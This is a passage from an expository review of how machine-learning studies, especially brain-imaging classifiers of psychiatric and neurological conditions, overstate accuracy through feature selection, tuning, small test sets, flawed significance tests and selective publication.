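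The program was a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best candidate and makes altered copies of it. It worked as follows:

1. It set aside 15% of the trials as a lock box.
2. It created ten lists of 64 weights, all between 0.95 and 1.05, to multiply the 64 frequency values.
3. It scored each list by training the classifier on 85% of the remaining trials and testing it on the other 15%, for ten random splits, and averaging the results.
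4. It kept the best list and made ten new ones by adding random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05 to its weights.
5. It repeated the scoring and copying for 400 generations.

The search scored 4,000 lists and trained 40,000 classifiers. No classifier was trained on its own test trials. The procedure resembles recursive feature elimination, a common technique that repeatedly drops the least useful features.

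The researchers ran the whole search 16 times. In all 16 tuning sets, the final score was significantly above chance. Only one of the 16 lock boxes gave a significant result, about what a 5% test should produce when there is nothing to find. The scores in the tuning sets rose over the generations without a corresponding rise in the lock boxes. (The researchers looked at the lock box after every generation to draw this comparison, which a real study must not do, but the search never used those scores.)

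The researchers tested significance on the tuning sets with a permutation test, which is normally a safe choice but failed here because it left out the search. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and retrained the classifier each time, but always with the final weights. The search had adapted those weights to the original labels, so the score on those labels stood out from the 1,000 scores on shuffled labels. A valid test would have repeated the 400-generation search for every shuffle, which means training 40 million classifiers.

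The full test is practical for a simpler analysis. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline*, a study of brain scans, shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the ranking and selection of features.

### Feature selection and tuning

Hosseini and colleagues kept the number of people fixed, but Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) varied it in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, partly to find out why small studies of autism report higher accuracies than large ones. Varma and Simon (2006) had already tuned classifiers on random data in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, but only with 40 cases.

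Vabalas and colleagues generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases, split equally between two classes, with 50 features of pure noise. They used two procedures and repeated the analysis 50 times at each sample size. The simpler procedure kept the ten features whose averages differed most between the classes, as measured by a t-test, and used them in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The more complex one used recursive feature elimination and a support vector machine with a radial kernel. Both also tuned the classifier's hyperparameters.

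They then compared five ways of estimating accuracy, which differ in whether the held-out cases influence the choice of features and hyperparameters.

| Scheme | Data used to select features | Data used for tuning | Average accuracy on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single training/test split | Training part | Training part | About 50% |
| Nested cross-validation | Training part of each round | Training part of each round | About 50% |
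| "K-fold" | All cases | All cases | Well above 50%, still above it at 1,000 cases |
| Only tuning nested | All cases | Training part of each round | Above 50% at every sample size |
| Only feature selection nested | Training part of each round | All cases | Close to 50% |

In the scheme called "K-fold", the researchers selected features and tuned hyperparameters on all the data, then split the cases into ten parts to train and test the resulting model. The name is misleading because the bias comes from the selection and tuning. K-fold cross-validation of a model with settings fixed beforehand does not have this bias.

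Vabalas and colleagues found that nested cross-validation and the single split averaged about 50% even in the smallest samples, so small size alone does not raise the average. They use this to dispute Combrisson and Jerbi's explanation that high scores on noise occur because small samples approximate randomness badly.

Selecting features on all the data did much more harm than tuning on all the data. When only the tuning used all the data, the support vector machine scored significantly above chance at 56% of the sample sizes, and logistic regression at only 2%. One reason is that feature selection had far more options to search. There are about 10 billion ways to pick ten features out of 50, while the support vector machine had 49 combinations of hyperparameters and logistic regression had 20. The researchers caution that tuning could matter more in analyses that depend less on feature selection.

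### Why the bias lasts, and the ratio of features to cases

A rough calculation explains why the bias persists at 1,000 cases. Take a simple classifier that compares a new case with the average of each class. In n cases, the difference between the class averages of a noise feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2/√n. Let m be the average squared difference of the selected features, relative to that of all noise features. For the top ten of 50, m is about 3.25. If the classifier uses k selected features, its expected cross-validated accuracy is approximately

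Φ((m − 1) × √(k/(mn)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Without selection, m is 1 and the accuracy is 50%, as it should be. With ten features selected from 50, the formula gives 65% for 100 cases and 55% for 1,000. The excess shrinks only with the square root of n, so getting it below one percentage point would take about 25,000 cases.

Expected accuracy also rises with the number of features to choose from. With 100 cases, it is 58% if the analyst picks ten features from 20, and 73% if the analyst picks ten from 200. Vabalas and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when they increased the number of features over this range at 100 cases. Recursive feature elimination inflated accuracy more than the t-test did, and the difference grew with the number of features.

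They also varied the ratio of features to cases from 1/3 to 20, with up to 446 cases. Higher ratios gave higher accuracies on noise with both procedures, and the formula may explain this. If an analyst always keeps the same share of the features, k grows with the number of features, and the inflated accuracy depends only on the ratio. Selecting 100 noise features from 500 with 1,000 cases inflates accuracy to 65%, the same as selecting ten from 50 with 100 cases. The ratio predicts accuracy less exactly when the analyst keeps a fixed number of features, as in the t-test procedure.

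Tuning had a less consistent effect. Enlarging the hyperparameter grid from 2 × 2 to 20 × 20 values increased the bias of the support vector machine, but a grid of up to 200 × 2 made no difference for logistic regression. The larger grid for logistic regression mostly added penalty strengths close to those already there, which give nearly the same scores and so add little bias.

### What changes when there is some signal

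Vabalas and colleagues repeated the comparison on data in which the averages of ten of the 50 features differed between the classes by half a standard deviation. With nested cross-validation and with the single split, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from around 700 cases, close to the 78.5% that the best possible classifier would achieve on these data.

The "K-fold" scheme again gave higher accuracies, but the gap was smaller than on pure noise at every sample size. Tests on noise therefore overstate the bias for data that contain a clear pattern. They are most relevant to studies with weak signals, where an inflated score can do the most harm.

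With fewer than 60 cases, the "K-fold" scheme often gave 100% accuracy. This inflation shrank as cases were added, so a researcher plotting accuracy against sample size could have missed that the classifier was improving.

### Nearly 50 analyses of one person's scans

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) examined how much ordinary choices of method change the result. He used brain scans of one person who had looked at pictures of faces and places in 12 sessions. He swapped the two labels in every other session, so the scans should give no consistent clue to the label across sessions.

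He ran almost 50 standard analyses, combining two types of classifier with different amounts of smoothing and numbers of selected voxels. With all 12 sessions, the cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions, the highest was 57%, and with four it was 71%. An analyst with four sessions who kept the best result would have reported 71% accuracy on labels that the scans could not predict.

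Independent noise is not enough to explain the 71% figure. Varoquaux puts the number of observations at around 100. With 100 independent observations, the best of 50 useless classifiers would average about 61%, and 71% would be more than four standard deviations above chance. These observations aren't independent, because scans taken seconds apart are very similar. The person's attention may also have drifted between sessions.

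Swapping the labels is a less clean test than shuffling them, because each session still contains the real difference between faces and places. The differences cancel only when normal and swapped sessions balance, and with four sessions, the result can depend heavily on which ones are in the training data. The 71% and Hosseini and colleagues' 0.516 don't estimate the same bias, because 71% is the most extreme of many scores from a single person, whereas 0.516 is an average over 1,000 runs.

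### When the baseline is not 50%

Interpreting these experiments requires knowing what a classifier would score without any bias. That score can be above or below 50%.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can push scores below chance. Suppose a study has 17 patients and 17 controls. Leaving out one patient leaves 16 patients and 17 controls for training. A model that finds no signal will lean slightly towards the more common label, "control", which is wrong for the patient left out. When a control is left out, the model leans towards "patient", which is also wrong. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on random data. A penalised logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and stay less close to the average of the training labels, had 0.48.

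The error can also go the other way. A rule that ignores the features and predicts the opposite of the average training label gets a perfect AUC of 1 on random labels. Austin and colleagues removed the problem by also dropping, in each round, one random training case with the opposite label to the held-out case, which keeps the balance of labels in the training data constant. Without such a correction, a downward bias could hide over-hyping, because a search that raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.5 would appear unbiased.

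Gais and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, also found that cross-validated linear classifiers can score considerably below chance when samples are small and effects are weak. This may partly explain why Varoquaux's scores with 12 sessions spread further below 50% than above it.

Groups within the data can push scores above chance. An experiment might compare two kinds of picture, with ten pictures of each kind and many trials per picture. A classifier can then learn to recognise the individual pictures and label new trials of them correctly, even if the two kinds do not differ in general. BCCN Munich's *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data* describes research showing that this bias depends on the number of groups and on how similar the trials within each group are. The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole groups, because shuffling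 single trials would break the link between a picture and its label and make the baseline too low.

### Comparing two equally good models

Researchers can also use random labels to check the statistical tests they use to compare models. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) drew samples of 100 to 2,000 cases from four large datasets and made two copies of each sample. They permuted the labels of the same share of cases in both copies, between 10% and 100%, but chose the cases independently for each copy. They trained the same algorithm on both copies. The two models had the same expected accuracy, so a valid test at the 5% level should have produced a significant difference at most 5% of the time.

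The two most common tests, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, wrongly found a significant difference about 19% of the time after one round of tenfold cross-validation. After 30 rounds with different splits, the rate rose to 77%, and with more rounds it approached 100%. Both tests treat every score as an independent measurement, but 30 rounds produce 300 scores from the same cases. Adding rounds therefore tends to shrink the p-value even when the difference exists only in that sample.

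To find out how common the mistake is, Zeng and colleagues also reviewed 210 published studies that had compared models in this way, all from journals with a high impact factor. Of these, 97% had used tests that ignore the dependence between scores. The review does not show how many of the reported differences were false, because some of the models really will have been better than their rivals.

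## Experiments that draw small samples from large datasets

Analysing pure noise can show that a procedure exaggerates, but most researchers study patterns that exist. To test how well small studies measure a real pattern, researchers need a dataset large enough to establish it reliably. They analyse the whole dataset and treat the result as the correct answer. Then they draw many small random samples from it, analyse each as if it were a separate study, and compare the results with the correct answer.

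Samples drawn from the same large dataset share recruitment rules, scanners and data processing. Differences in these cause much of the disagreement between separate studies, so results from separate studies probably vary more than those from these samples.

The samples also have to be much smaller than the dataset. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, simulated 1,000 people with 1,225 brain measurements unrelated to their behaviour. They then drew new samples of 1,000 from these people, allowing repeats, and checked how often correlations that were significant in the original data were significant again. This happened 63% of the time, compared with the 5% expected in fresh data, because the new samples came from data that already contained those chance correlations. The bias largely disappeared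 when the samples were at most a tenth of the size of the dataset.

### Diagnosing depression from brain scans

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) used anatomical brain scans of 934 people with major depression and 934 healthy people in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. They reduced each scan to 58,255 measurements of grey matter and trained a linear support vector machine with default hyperparameters. With the full dataset, the classifier was right 61% of the time.

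For every sample size from 4 to 150, they drew 1,000 samples with equal numbers of patients and controls and applied leave-one-out cross-validation to each, training 11.3 million classifiers in all. This procedure combines the effects of small training sets and small test sets, so they also ran two experiments to separate the two effects. In one, they trained classifiers on samples of 4 to 150 people and tested each on 300 others. In the other, they trained a single classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on samples of 4 to 150 people, drawn from a pool of 300.

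| Experiment | Sample size | Lowest and highest accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 10% to 95% | 15 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 35% to 81% | 6 |
| Only the training set is small | 20 | 32% to 69% | 7.1 |
| Only the training set is small | 100 | 51% to 70% | 3.0 |
| Only the test set is small | 20 | 35% to 95% | 10 |
| Only the test set is small | 100 | 51% to 79% | 4 |

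In the leave-one-out experiment, 13% of the samples of 20 people gave an accuracy of 70% or more, compared with 2% of the samples of 100. (The abstract gives 75% as the highest accuracy for 100 people, but the results section gives 81%.)

In a 2019 preprint, Flint and colleagues found that small samples did not raise the average accuracy, which was 56% for 20 people, 59% for 50 and 60% for 100. A typical small study would therefore slightly underestimate what the full data can achieve. Small studies that report 80% or more probably do so by chance, and Flint and colleagues point out that researchers are less likely to publish low accuracies.

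The experiments with separate training and test sets show that small test sets caused most of the overestimation, as the binomial formula predicts. A classifier trained on only 20 people could perform very badly, but it never scored above 69% when tested on 300 people. A classifier trained on 1,254 people scored as high as 95% when tested on 20.

Two checks support this explanation. Flint and colleagues repeated the experiments with a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans, and with 48 other combinations of classifier, feature selection and dimension reduction. The scores scattered in the same way each time.

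Even with 100 people in each test set, 13% of the test sets gave an accuracy of 70% or more. A standard deviation of 4 points around 61% would give only about 2%. The scores for 100 people ranged from 51% to 79%, with a midpoint of 65%, so the 300 people in the pool may have been easier to classify than average. A difference of 4 points would not be unusual for a group of 300.

### The 2018 depression competition

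The scans came from the Predictive Analytics Competition of 2018, which the same research group had organised. Its full dataset covered 2,240 people. The organisers gave the teams scans and diagnoses for 1,792 of them and held back the other 448 for the final ranking. About 170 people in 49 teams took part, and their models reached accuracies between 60% and 65%. Earlier studies with far fewer people had reported 80% or more.

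The organisers ranked the teams by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of patients and controls that a model classifies correctly. The winner scored 65%, recognising 53% of the patients and 77% of the controls, and the next four teams scored 63% or 64%. With 448 people in the test set, chance moves a score by about 2 points, so the ranking of the top five means little. Deep learning had no advantage over simpler methods.

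Some of this accuracy may have had nothing to do with depression. The scans came from three scanners, and one had been used for far more patients than controls. According to the counts in the preprint, guessing the diagnosis from the scanner alone would have been right 62% of the time in the balanced sample of 1,868 people. In the full competition data, its balanced accuracy would also have been about 62%. Flint and colleagues report that the scanners had no effect on performance, so the match with the classifier's 61% may be a coincidence. But it is a reason to be cautious about treating 61% as a measure of how visible depression is in the brain.

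### Why the size of the training set mattered so little

Flint and colleagues saw no further gain in accuracy once the training set had about 30 people. The formulas for regression suggest that a model with 58,255 features and 30 cases should learn almost nothing. The researchers' explanation is that the classifier needed only a simple linear rule, which a handful of cases can approximate.

The number of cases a classifier needs depends on how the signal is distributed among the features. Suppose a single feature carried all of the signal and the best possible accuracy was 61%. The classifier would only have to learn which group tends to score higher and roughly where to put the boundary. With 15 people in each group, it would correctly identify the higher-scoring group about 94% of the time, and its average accuracy on new people would be close to 60%.

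Suppose 1,000 independent measurements each carried an equal small share of the same signal. After training on 30 people, a classifier that compares each new person with each group's average would do barely better than guessing. Even with 1,254 training cases, it would be right only about 53% of the time.

The flat learning curve therefore suggests that the usable signal lay in a few strong directions, such as a difference across much of the brain or, possibly, a difference between scanners. Such directions are likely because neighbouring brain measurements are highly correlated. A low accuracy ceiling also makes improvement harder to see, because a classifier that can never exceed 61% can beat guessing by at most 11 points.

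Flint and colleagues advise researchers not to discard a model because it was trained on few cases, and to test any promising model on a large independent set. They suggest sharing models online so other groups can test them on their own data. This is good advice for simple models and strong directions. Flint's group expects models that can learn more complicated rules to need more training data, although the deep learning models in the competition did not benefit from about 1,000 cases.

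Training size matters much more in other brain-imaging tasks. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) predicted people's cognitive ability from functional scans, which record brain activity over time. With 14-minute scans, increasing the training set from 200 to 700 participants raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.33 to 0.45.

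### Linear models and deep learning in stroke

The best kind of model can also change with the size of the training set. In *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms for the prediction of stroke severity*, Bourached, Bonkhoff and colleagues (2024) compared a penalised linear model with an eight-layer neural network. Both predicted stroke severity, on a scale from 0 to 42, from the location of the brain damage. The data covered 1,430 patients, and the researchers compressed each map of the damage from about 900,000 voxels to 504 numbers.

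They split the patients at random into 915 for training, 229 for validation and 286 for testing, and repeated this 500 times. Each time, they trained both models on 100, 300 and 900 of the training patients. They used the validation patients to choose among 49 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength. The table shows the average R² on the test patients.

| Training patients | Linear model | Neural network |
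|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.279 | 0.250 |
| 300 | 0.292 | 0.296 |
| 900 | 0.316 | 0.337 |

The linear model predicted better than the network with 100 patients, about equally well with 300, and worse with 900. The bias-variance trade-off predicts this pattern, since the network is more flexible. Going from 100 patients to 900 raised R² by 0.09 for the network and by 0.04 for the linear model.

The experiment probably overstates performance with 100 patients, because the researchers used 229 other patients to choose the hyperparameters. A real study of 100 patients would have to tune on those same 100, which would probably reduce the network's performance more because it is harder to tune.

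Bourached and colleagues compared results by checking whether their 95% confidence intervals, each about 0.006 either way, overlapped. These intervals are narrow because they describe an average over 500 splits of the same patients. If the researchers calculated them in the usual way, R² varied by about 0.07 from one split to the next, more than three times the network's lead at 900 patients. The gap between the models varies less than either score because both were tested on the same patients. Still, a single study with one split might well have ranked the models in the opposite order.

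### Linking brain differences to abilities and symptoms

Brain-wide association studies look for links between differences in people's brains and differences in their abilities or psychiatric symptoms. The typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants, partly because scanning costs about $1,000 an hour.

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. Much of their analysis used the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study of American children aged 9 and 10. They removed children who moved too much in the scanner, which left 3,928. They calculated about 11 million correlations, each between one brain measurement and one trait.

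The median absolute correlation was 0.01, only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in separate data was 0.16. With 25 people, 99% of the sample correlations fell within 0.52 of the true value, as expected from a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2. Two studies of this size can therefore find strong correlations of opposite sign, even if both are done correctly.

Marek and colleagues also counted how often a significant correlation in one sample was significant again, with the same sign, in another sample of the same size. This happened about 5% of the time in samples of fewer than 500 people and 25% of the time in samples of about 2,000. In samples of 1,000, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size. They calculated that detecting the strongest 1% of correlations with 80% power takes about 2,200 people at the usual 5% significance level,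 and 9,500 after correcting for the number of tests.

Burns and colleagues argue that even these results are too optimistic, because some of the samples were as large as the dataset. With the corrected threshold, Marek and colleagues estimated power of up to 68% for 3,928 children. Samples of 4,000 people from the much larger UK Biobank, a British health database, had power of about 1% at the same threshold. Burns and colleagues conclude that studies of single brain measurements need tens of thousands of people. A direct calculation supports their criticism, since a true correlation of 0.06 would pass the corrected threshold in only about 6% of samples of 3,928.

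### A perfect correlation from 50 people

Multivariate methods combine many brain measurements into one prediction, so they can find stronger links than those found with any single measurement. They are also more flexible, so they overfit more. When Marek and colleagues fitted multivariate models to one half of the ABCD data, the average correlation between brain and trait was 0.46 in that half and 0.17 in the other.

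A correlation found in a small sample can disappear entirely in new data. In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) studied 40,514 people from the UK Biobank, using 162 measurements of white matter and 43 cognitive test scores. They reduced each set of variables to 20 components, then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of brain components and the weighted sum of test-score components that correlate most strongly with each other.

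They repeated the analysis 100 times at each sample size, testing the fitted weights on people outside the training sample. With 50 people, the correlation was 1.00 in the training data and averaged −0.03 in the test data, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

Random numbers would have given the same perfect fit, as noise features can in a regression. Data from 50 people vary in 49 dimensions, and Wang and colleagues also removed the influence of 18 other variables, such as height and blood pressure, which leaves at most about 31. Two sets of 20 components must overlap in 31 dimensions, so some combination of brain components will match some combination of test components exactly.

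They also tried a version that split the training data repeatedly, fitted 100 models and averaged them. With 50 people, the correlations from this version averaged about zero in both the training and the test data. Averaging therefore stopped the model from appearing to fit perfectly, but it could not reveal a link that the sample was too small to show. The two versions overfitted by similar amounts in samples of more than about 100 people, and the gap between training and test correlations came close to zero only above 1,000.

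In the largest samples, the test correlation reached 0.33. About 500 people were enough for a test correlation clearly above chance and for a stable ranking of the variables that contributed most. Wang and colleagues conclude that such studies need hundreds of people rather than thousands. However, they did not remove the effect of age, because earlier work had found that doing so reduces the correlations to near zero. Much of the correlation found with 500 people may therefore arise because brains and test scores both change with age.

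### Studies that need fewer people

The number of people required depends on the strength of the link. Wang and colleagues also separately analysed people with a history of psychoactive substance use. With 487 of them, the test correlation averaged 0.24, while reaching that level in a healthy group took 1,116 people. The researchers could not determine why the link was stronger in the substance-use group.

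In a paper on brain-wide association studies (BWAS), *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) objected to how Marek and colleagues measured overfitting in multivariate models. Spisak and colleagues pointed out that the correlation of 0.46 came from the data used to fit the models, whereas standard practice is to use cross-validation. In their analysis, cross-validated correlations were not inflated on average at any sample size. When they shuffled the outcomes, the training correlation was still about 0.5, but the cross-validated correlation averaged about zero.

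They then estimated the sample sizes needed in the Human Connectome Project, a set of high-quality scans of about 1,000 young adults. Using ridge regression, they found that 75 to 500 people were enough to replicate the link with brain activity for five of six traits. They also calculated that a model explaining 1% of the variance in a trait needs about 800 people for 80% power in a replication, and one explaining 2% needs about 400.

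Marek's team answered in *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023). They ran their critics' code on the ABCD study, a more diverse dataset from 21 sites, for 64 combinations of a brain measure and a trait. Of these, 31% replicated with 1,000 training participants, 14% with 500 and none with 75. They noted that the critics had analyzed only six traits, age and five closely related cognitive measures, which are easier to predict than most psychiatric symptoms.

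The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Spisak and colleagues show that the strongest links are detectable in a few hundred people with good scans, and they warn against generalising from their six traits. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues show that most links are weaker. They also acknowledge that repeatedly sampling one dataset, as both teams did, overestimates how well results would hold up in a new and more diverse one. They cite models trained on white Americans that predicted poorly for African Americans, and the reverse.

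Study design can also make a link easier to detect. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, drew samples from the UK Biobank with different age distributions and tested the link between age and total grey matter volume. They needed about 200 people for 80% replicability when most were near the average age, but fewer than 100 when the sample consisted mainly of the youngest and oldest. A wider spread of ages increases the variance of the signal while the noise stays the same. The gain does not carry over to prediction in the general population, where most people are not at the extremes.

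Scanning people more than once can help too. In a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, Kang and colleagues found that a second scan of each person increased the standardised strength of the link with age by 156%, while further scans added little. Marek and colleagues call for thousands of participants, but not in studies that follow changes within the same person or compare people before and after a treatment.

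Longer scans raise the population signal-to-noise ratio by reducing the noise in each person's measurements. Ooi and colleagues found that, for scans of up to 20 minutes, doubling the scan time improved predictions about as much as doubling the number of people. Beyond 20 minutes, adding people helped more. With 200 people, extending the scans from 14 to 58 minutes raised the correlation only to 0.40, a smaller gain than from adding 500 people. Because recruiting each participant also costs money, 30-minute scans were on average the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, saving 22% compared with 10-minute scans.

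## Surveys of published studies by sample size

Larger published studies tend to report lower accuracy, even though, setting aside double descent, a model trained on more cases should predict at least as well as one trained on fewer. In the experiments that sampled one large depression dataset, average accuracy did rise slightly with sample size.

### The trend in brain imaging and psychiatry

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* surveyed 55 studies, found by April 2019, that had used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. The trend was similar in the 41 studies that used brain scans (−0.64) and in a mixed group of nine studies that used other data, such as eye tracking and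 blood chemistry (−0.90). It was also consistent from year to year.

Varoquaux pooled the sample sizes of 642 neuroimaging studies, drawn from four earlier reviews and a literature search, and found a median of 89. In the reviewed studies, typical accuracy was higher when samples were small. One of the four reviews, by Arbabshirani and colleagues, found this pattern in six conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and depression.

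Other researchers calculated correlations for single disorders. Flint and colleagues cite Neuhaus and Popescu's analysis of studies of schizophrenia, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, examined studies based on anatomical scans, separating people with established schizophrenia from people in their first episode of psychosis. The meta-analysis *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* pooled several disorders.

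| Studies | Correlation between sample size and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autism, all kinds of data | −0.70 |
| First-episode psychosis, anatomical scans | −0.59 |
| ADHD | −0.43 |
| Established schizophrenia, anatomical scans | −0.41 |
| Schizophrenia (Neuhaus and Popescu) | −0.34 |
| Depression | −0.32 |
| Several psychiatric disorders, deep learning | −0.32 |

All seven correlations are negative, but some are better supported than others. Vieira and colleagues dropped one study as an outlier before calculating the −0.59. The deep-learning correlation shrinks to 0.02 among the schizophrenia studies but is −0.42 among the autism studies. Pooling disorders can by itself create a negative correlation if the disorders that are harder to detect have larger datasets.

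### Surveys from 2026

The pattern persists in recent work, though it is weaker in some fields. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, reviewed 264 studies that tried to detect the disease from voice, gait, handwriting, brain scans and other data. The median study had 105 participants, and the median accuracy of each study's best model was 95.3%. Across the 209 studies that gave both figures, the rank correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.22. By type of data, it ranged from −0.39 for electrical brain recordings to +0.18 for brain scans, and combining these within-type correlations gave −0.14. The correlations may be weak partly because accuracies this close to 100% leave little room for a trend.

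Outside brain disorders, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* compared studies of up to 1,000 participants with larger ones. The smaller studies reported detecting a larger share of true cases, with a lower rate of false alarms. If the analysis used the customary log-odds scale, their odds of detecting a case were about twice those of the larger studies, and their odds of a false alarm were less than half.

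Small samples also remain common. In *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness*, a review of brain recordings from people with disorders of consciousness, 16 of 30 studies had fewer than 50 patients. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* describes machine-learning studies that each had 19 to 274 people at high risk of psychosis and reported accuracies of 80 to 91%. Only one of these studies tested its model on an independent group.

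A test set with many classes can contain few samples of each. *Voice disorders classification using machine learning* covers 80 articles, whose test sets averaged about 118 samples. More than half of the articles used four or more classes, which leaves roughly 25 samples or fewer per class. If a classifier's true accuracy on a class is 80%, its measured accuracy on 25 samples has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

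### How noise, choice and selection combine

Chance makes the accuracies measured in small studies vary widely, but they fall below the true accuracy about as often as above it, so chance alone does not make average accuracy fall as sample size grows. That trend appears when analysts discard low scores in favour of a better-scoring analysis, or when nobody publishes them. Varoquaux describes the scientific literature as a filter that mostly lets significant results through.

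Suppose many teams study the same disorder, and every classifier they build is truly right 65% of the time, whatever the size of the study. Each team tries ten analyses, whose scores have a correlation of 0.75 because they use the same people, and keeps the best. Journals publish a study only if its score reaches 70%, except that they publish every study of 1,000 people. With a bell-curve approximation, the results are:

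| People in the study | Average best score | Share of studies published | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71% | 55% | 76% |
| 80 | 69% | 43% | 74% |
| 200 | 68% | 22% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 100% | 66% |

Published accuracy falls by ten points although the true accuracy stays the same. In reality, the small studies would also have worse models, so they would overstate accuracy by more than they do here.

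The publication threshold causes most of the exaggeration in this example. If each team ran only one analysis, the published studies of 40 people would still average 75%, but only 25% of studies that size would be published, rather than 55%. Trying ten analyses therefore mainly lets more chance results pass the threshold. With a lower threshold, the choice among analyses would account for more of the exaggeration.

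Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, built a general model of this process. They write the average accuracy that teams measure with n cases as

A + αn^β + ζ/√n

Here A is the accuracy that unlimited data would allow. The second term, in which α and β are negative, is the shortfall from training on limited data, and ζ/√n is the inflation from reusing test data. Individual scores scatter around this average with a standard deviation σ that also shrinks with √n. Teams publish only the scores above a threshold, which is lower for larger studies. The average published score then exceeds the average measured score by

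σ × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

where z is the distance from the measured average to the threshold in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to its left. The same formula gives the last column of the table for the three smaller sizes.

Saidi and colleagues then worked backwards from published scores to the learning curve. They first tested the method on simulated teams that selected features on all their data and reported only high scores, and it recovered a curve close to the true one. Applied to surveys of brain-scan studies, it gave these estimates of A, which they compared with large studies published later:

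| Condition | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The estimates are consistent with the large studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. For autism, Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's model could still improve. It is at least as plausible that the correction removed too little of the exaggeration, since autism showed the strongest trend in the earlier table. The method also assumes that all models in a field share one learning curve, although they use different algorithms and data from different patients.

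### Evidence of selective publication

The evidence that researchers withhold disappointing results is indirect, because unpublished studies can't be surveyed. A funnel plot shows each study's result against its sample size. If researchers publish everything, the small studies should scatter evenly around the average in a symmetrical funnel, whereas withheld results will leave a gap on one side. Vieira and colleagues found a significant asymmetry in favour of high accuracies among anatomical-scan studies of psychosis (p = 0.013). An earlier meta-analysis of schizophrenia by Kambeitz and colleagues had found none when it pooled all types of scan.

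*The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a meta-analysis of depression studies that used resting-state brain scans, found that sample size was significantly related to the shares of patients and healthy people whom the models classified correctly. Its funnel-plot test gave p = 0.07, which it reported as no publication bias. Reviewers often use a 10% cutoff for this test because it has little power, and by that standard the plot was asymmetric. The asymmetry could come from publication bias or from overfitting in small studies, which would tilt the funnel in the same way.

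*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which deals with appendicitis in children, notes that selection can also happen within a study when researchers emphasise the most favourable metric or data split. It cites a review of cancer prediction models in which more than half of the studies used overly strong language and about a quarter reported conclusions inconsistent with their results. Journals' preference for new methods adds to the pressure to report favourable results. According to *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets found no significant differences between the best ones, so many reported gains from new methods may be noise.

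### More varied patients and scanners

Larger studies may also face a harder task. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, found that small schizophrenia studies could reach accuracies of 90% or more. Once studies had more than 50 people per group, the highest accuracy fell steadily, to below 70% in those with more than 150. They proposed that small studies can easily apply strict entry criteria and recruit people who live nearby, while large ones must relax the criteria and recruit over a wider area. Patients who vary more share fewer brain abnormalities that a classifier can learn. Large studies may also need several scanners, which add further variation.

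Models lose accuracy when the patients change. Vieira and colleagues cite a model that separated people with established schizophrenia from healthy people with 74% accuracy, but was only 56% accurate for people in their first episode. In their own study of 956 people at five sites, the two best models were about 70% accurate at the site where they were trained and between 49% and 61% accurate at the other four. This drop is consistent with differences between sites, but the two scores of about 70% were also the highest of 60 (five sites, three sets of features and four classifiers), so luck probably raised them.

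Variation among patients cannot be the whole explanation. Flint and colleagues drew every small sample in their subsampling experiments at random from the same dataset, so unusually uniform patients cannot account for the wide scatter of scores. They saw the same scatter with a dummy classifier. These experiments do not prove that chance produced the published scores. Varoquaux also cites a study by Abraham and colleagues in which pooling data from several sites improved the prediction of autism, even though autism varies greatly between people.

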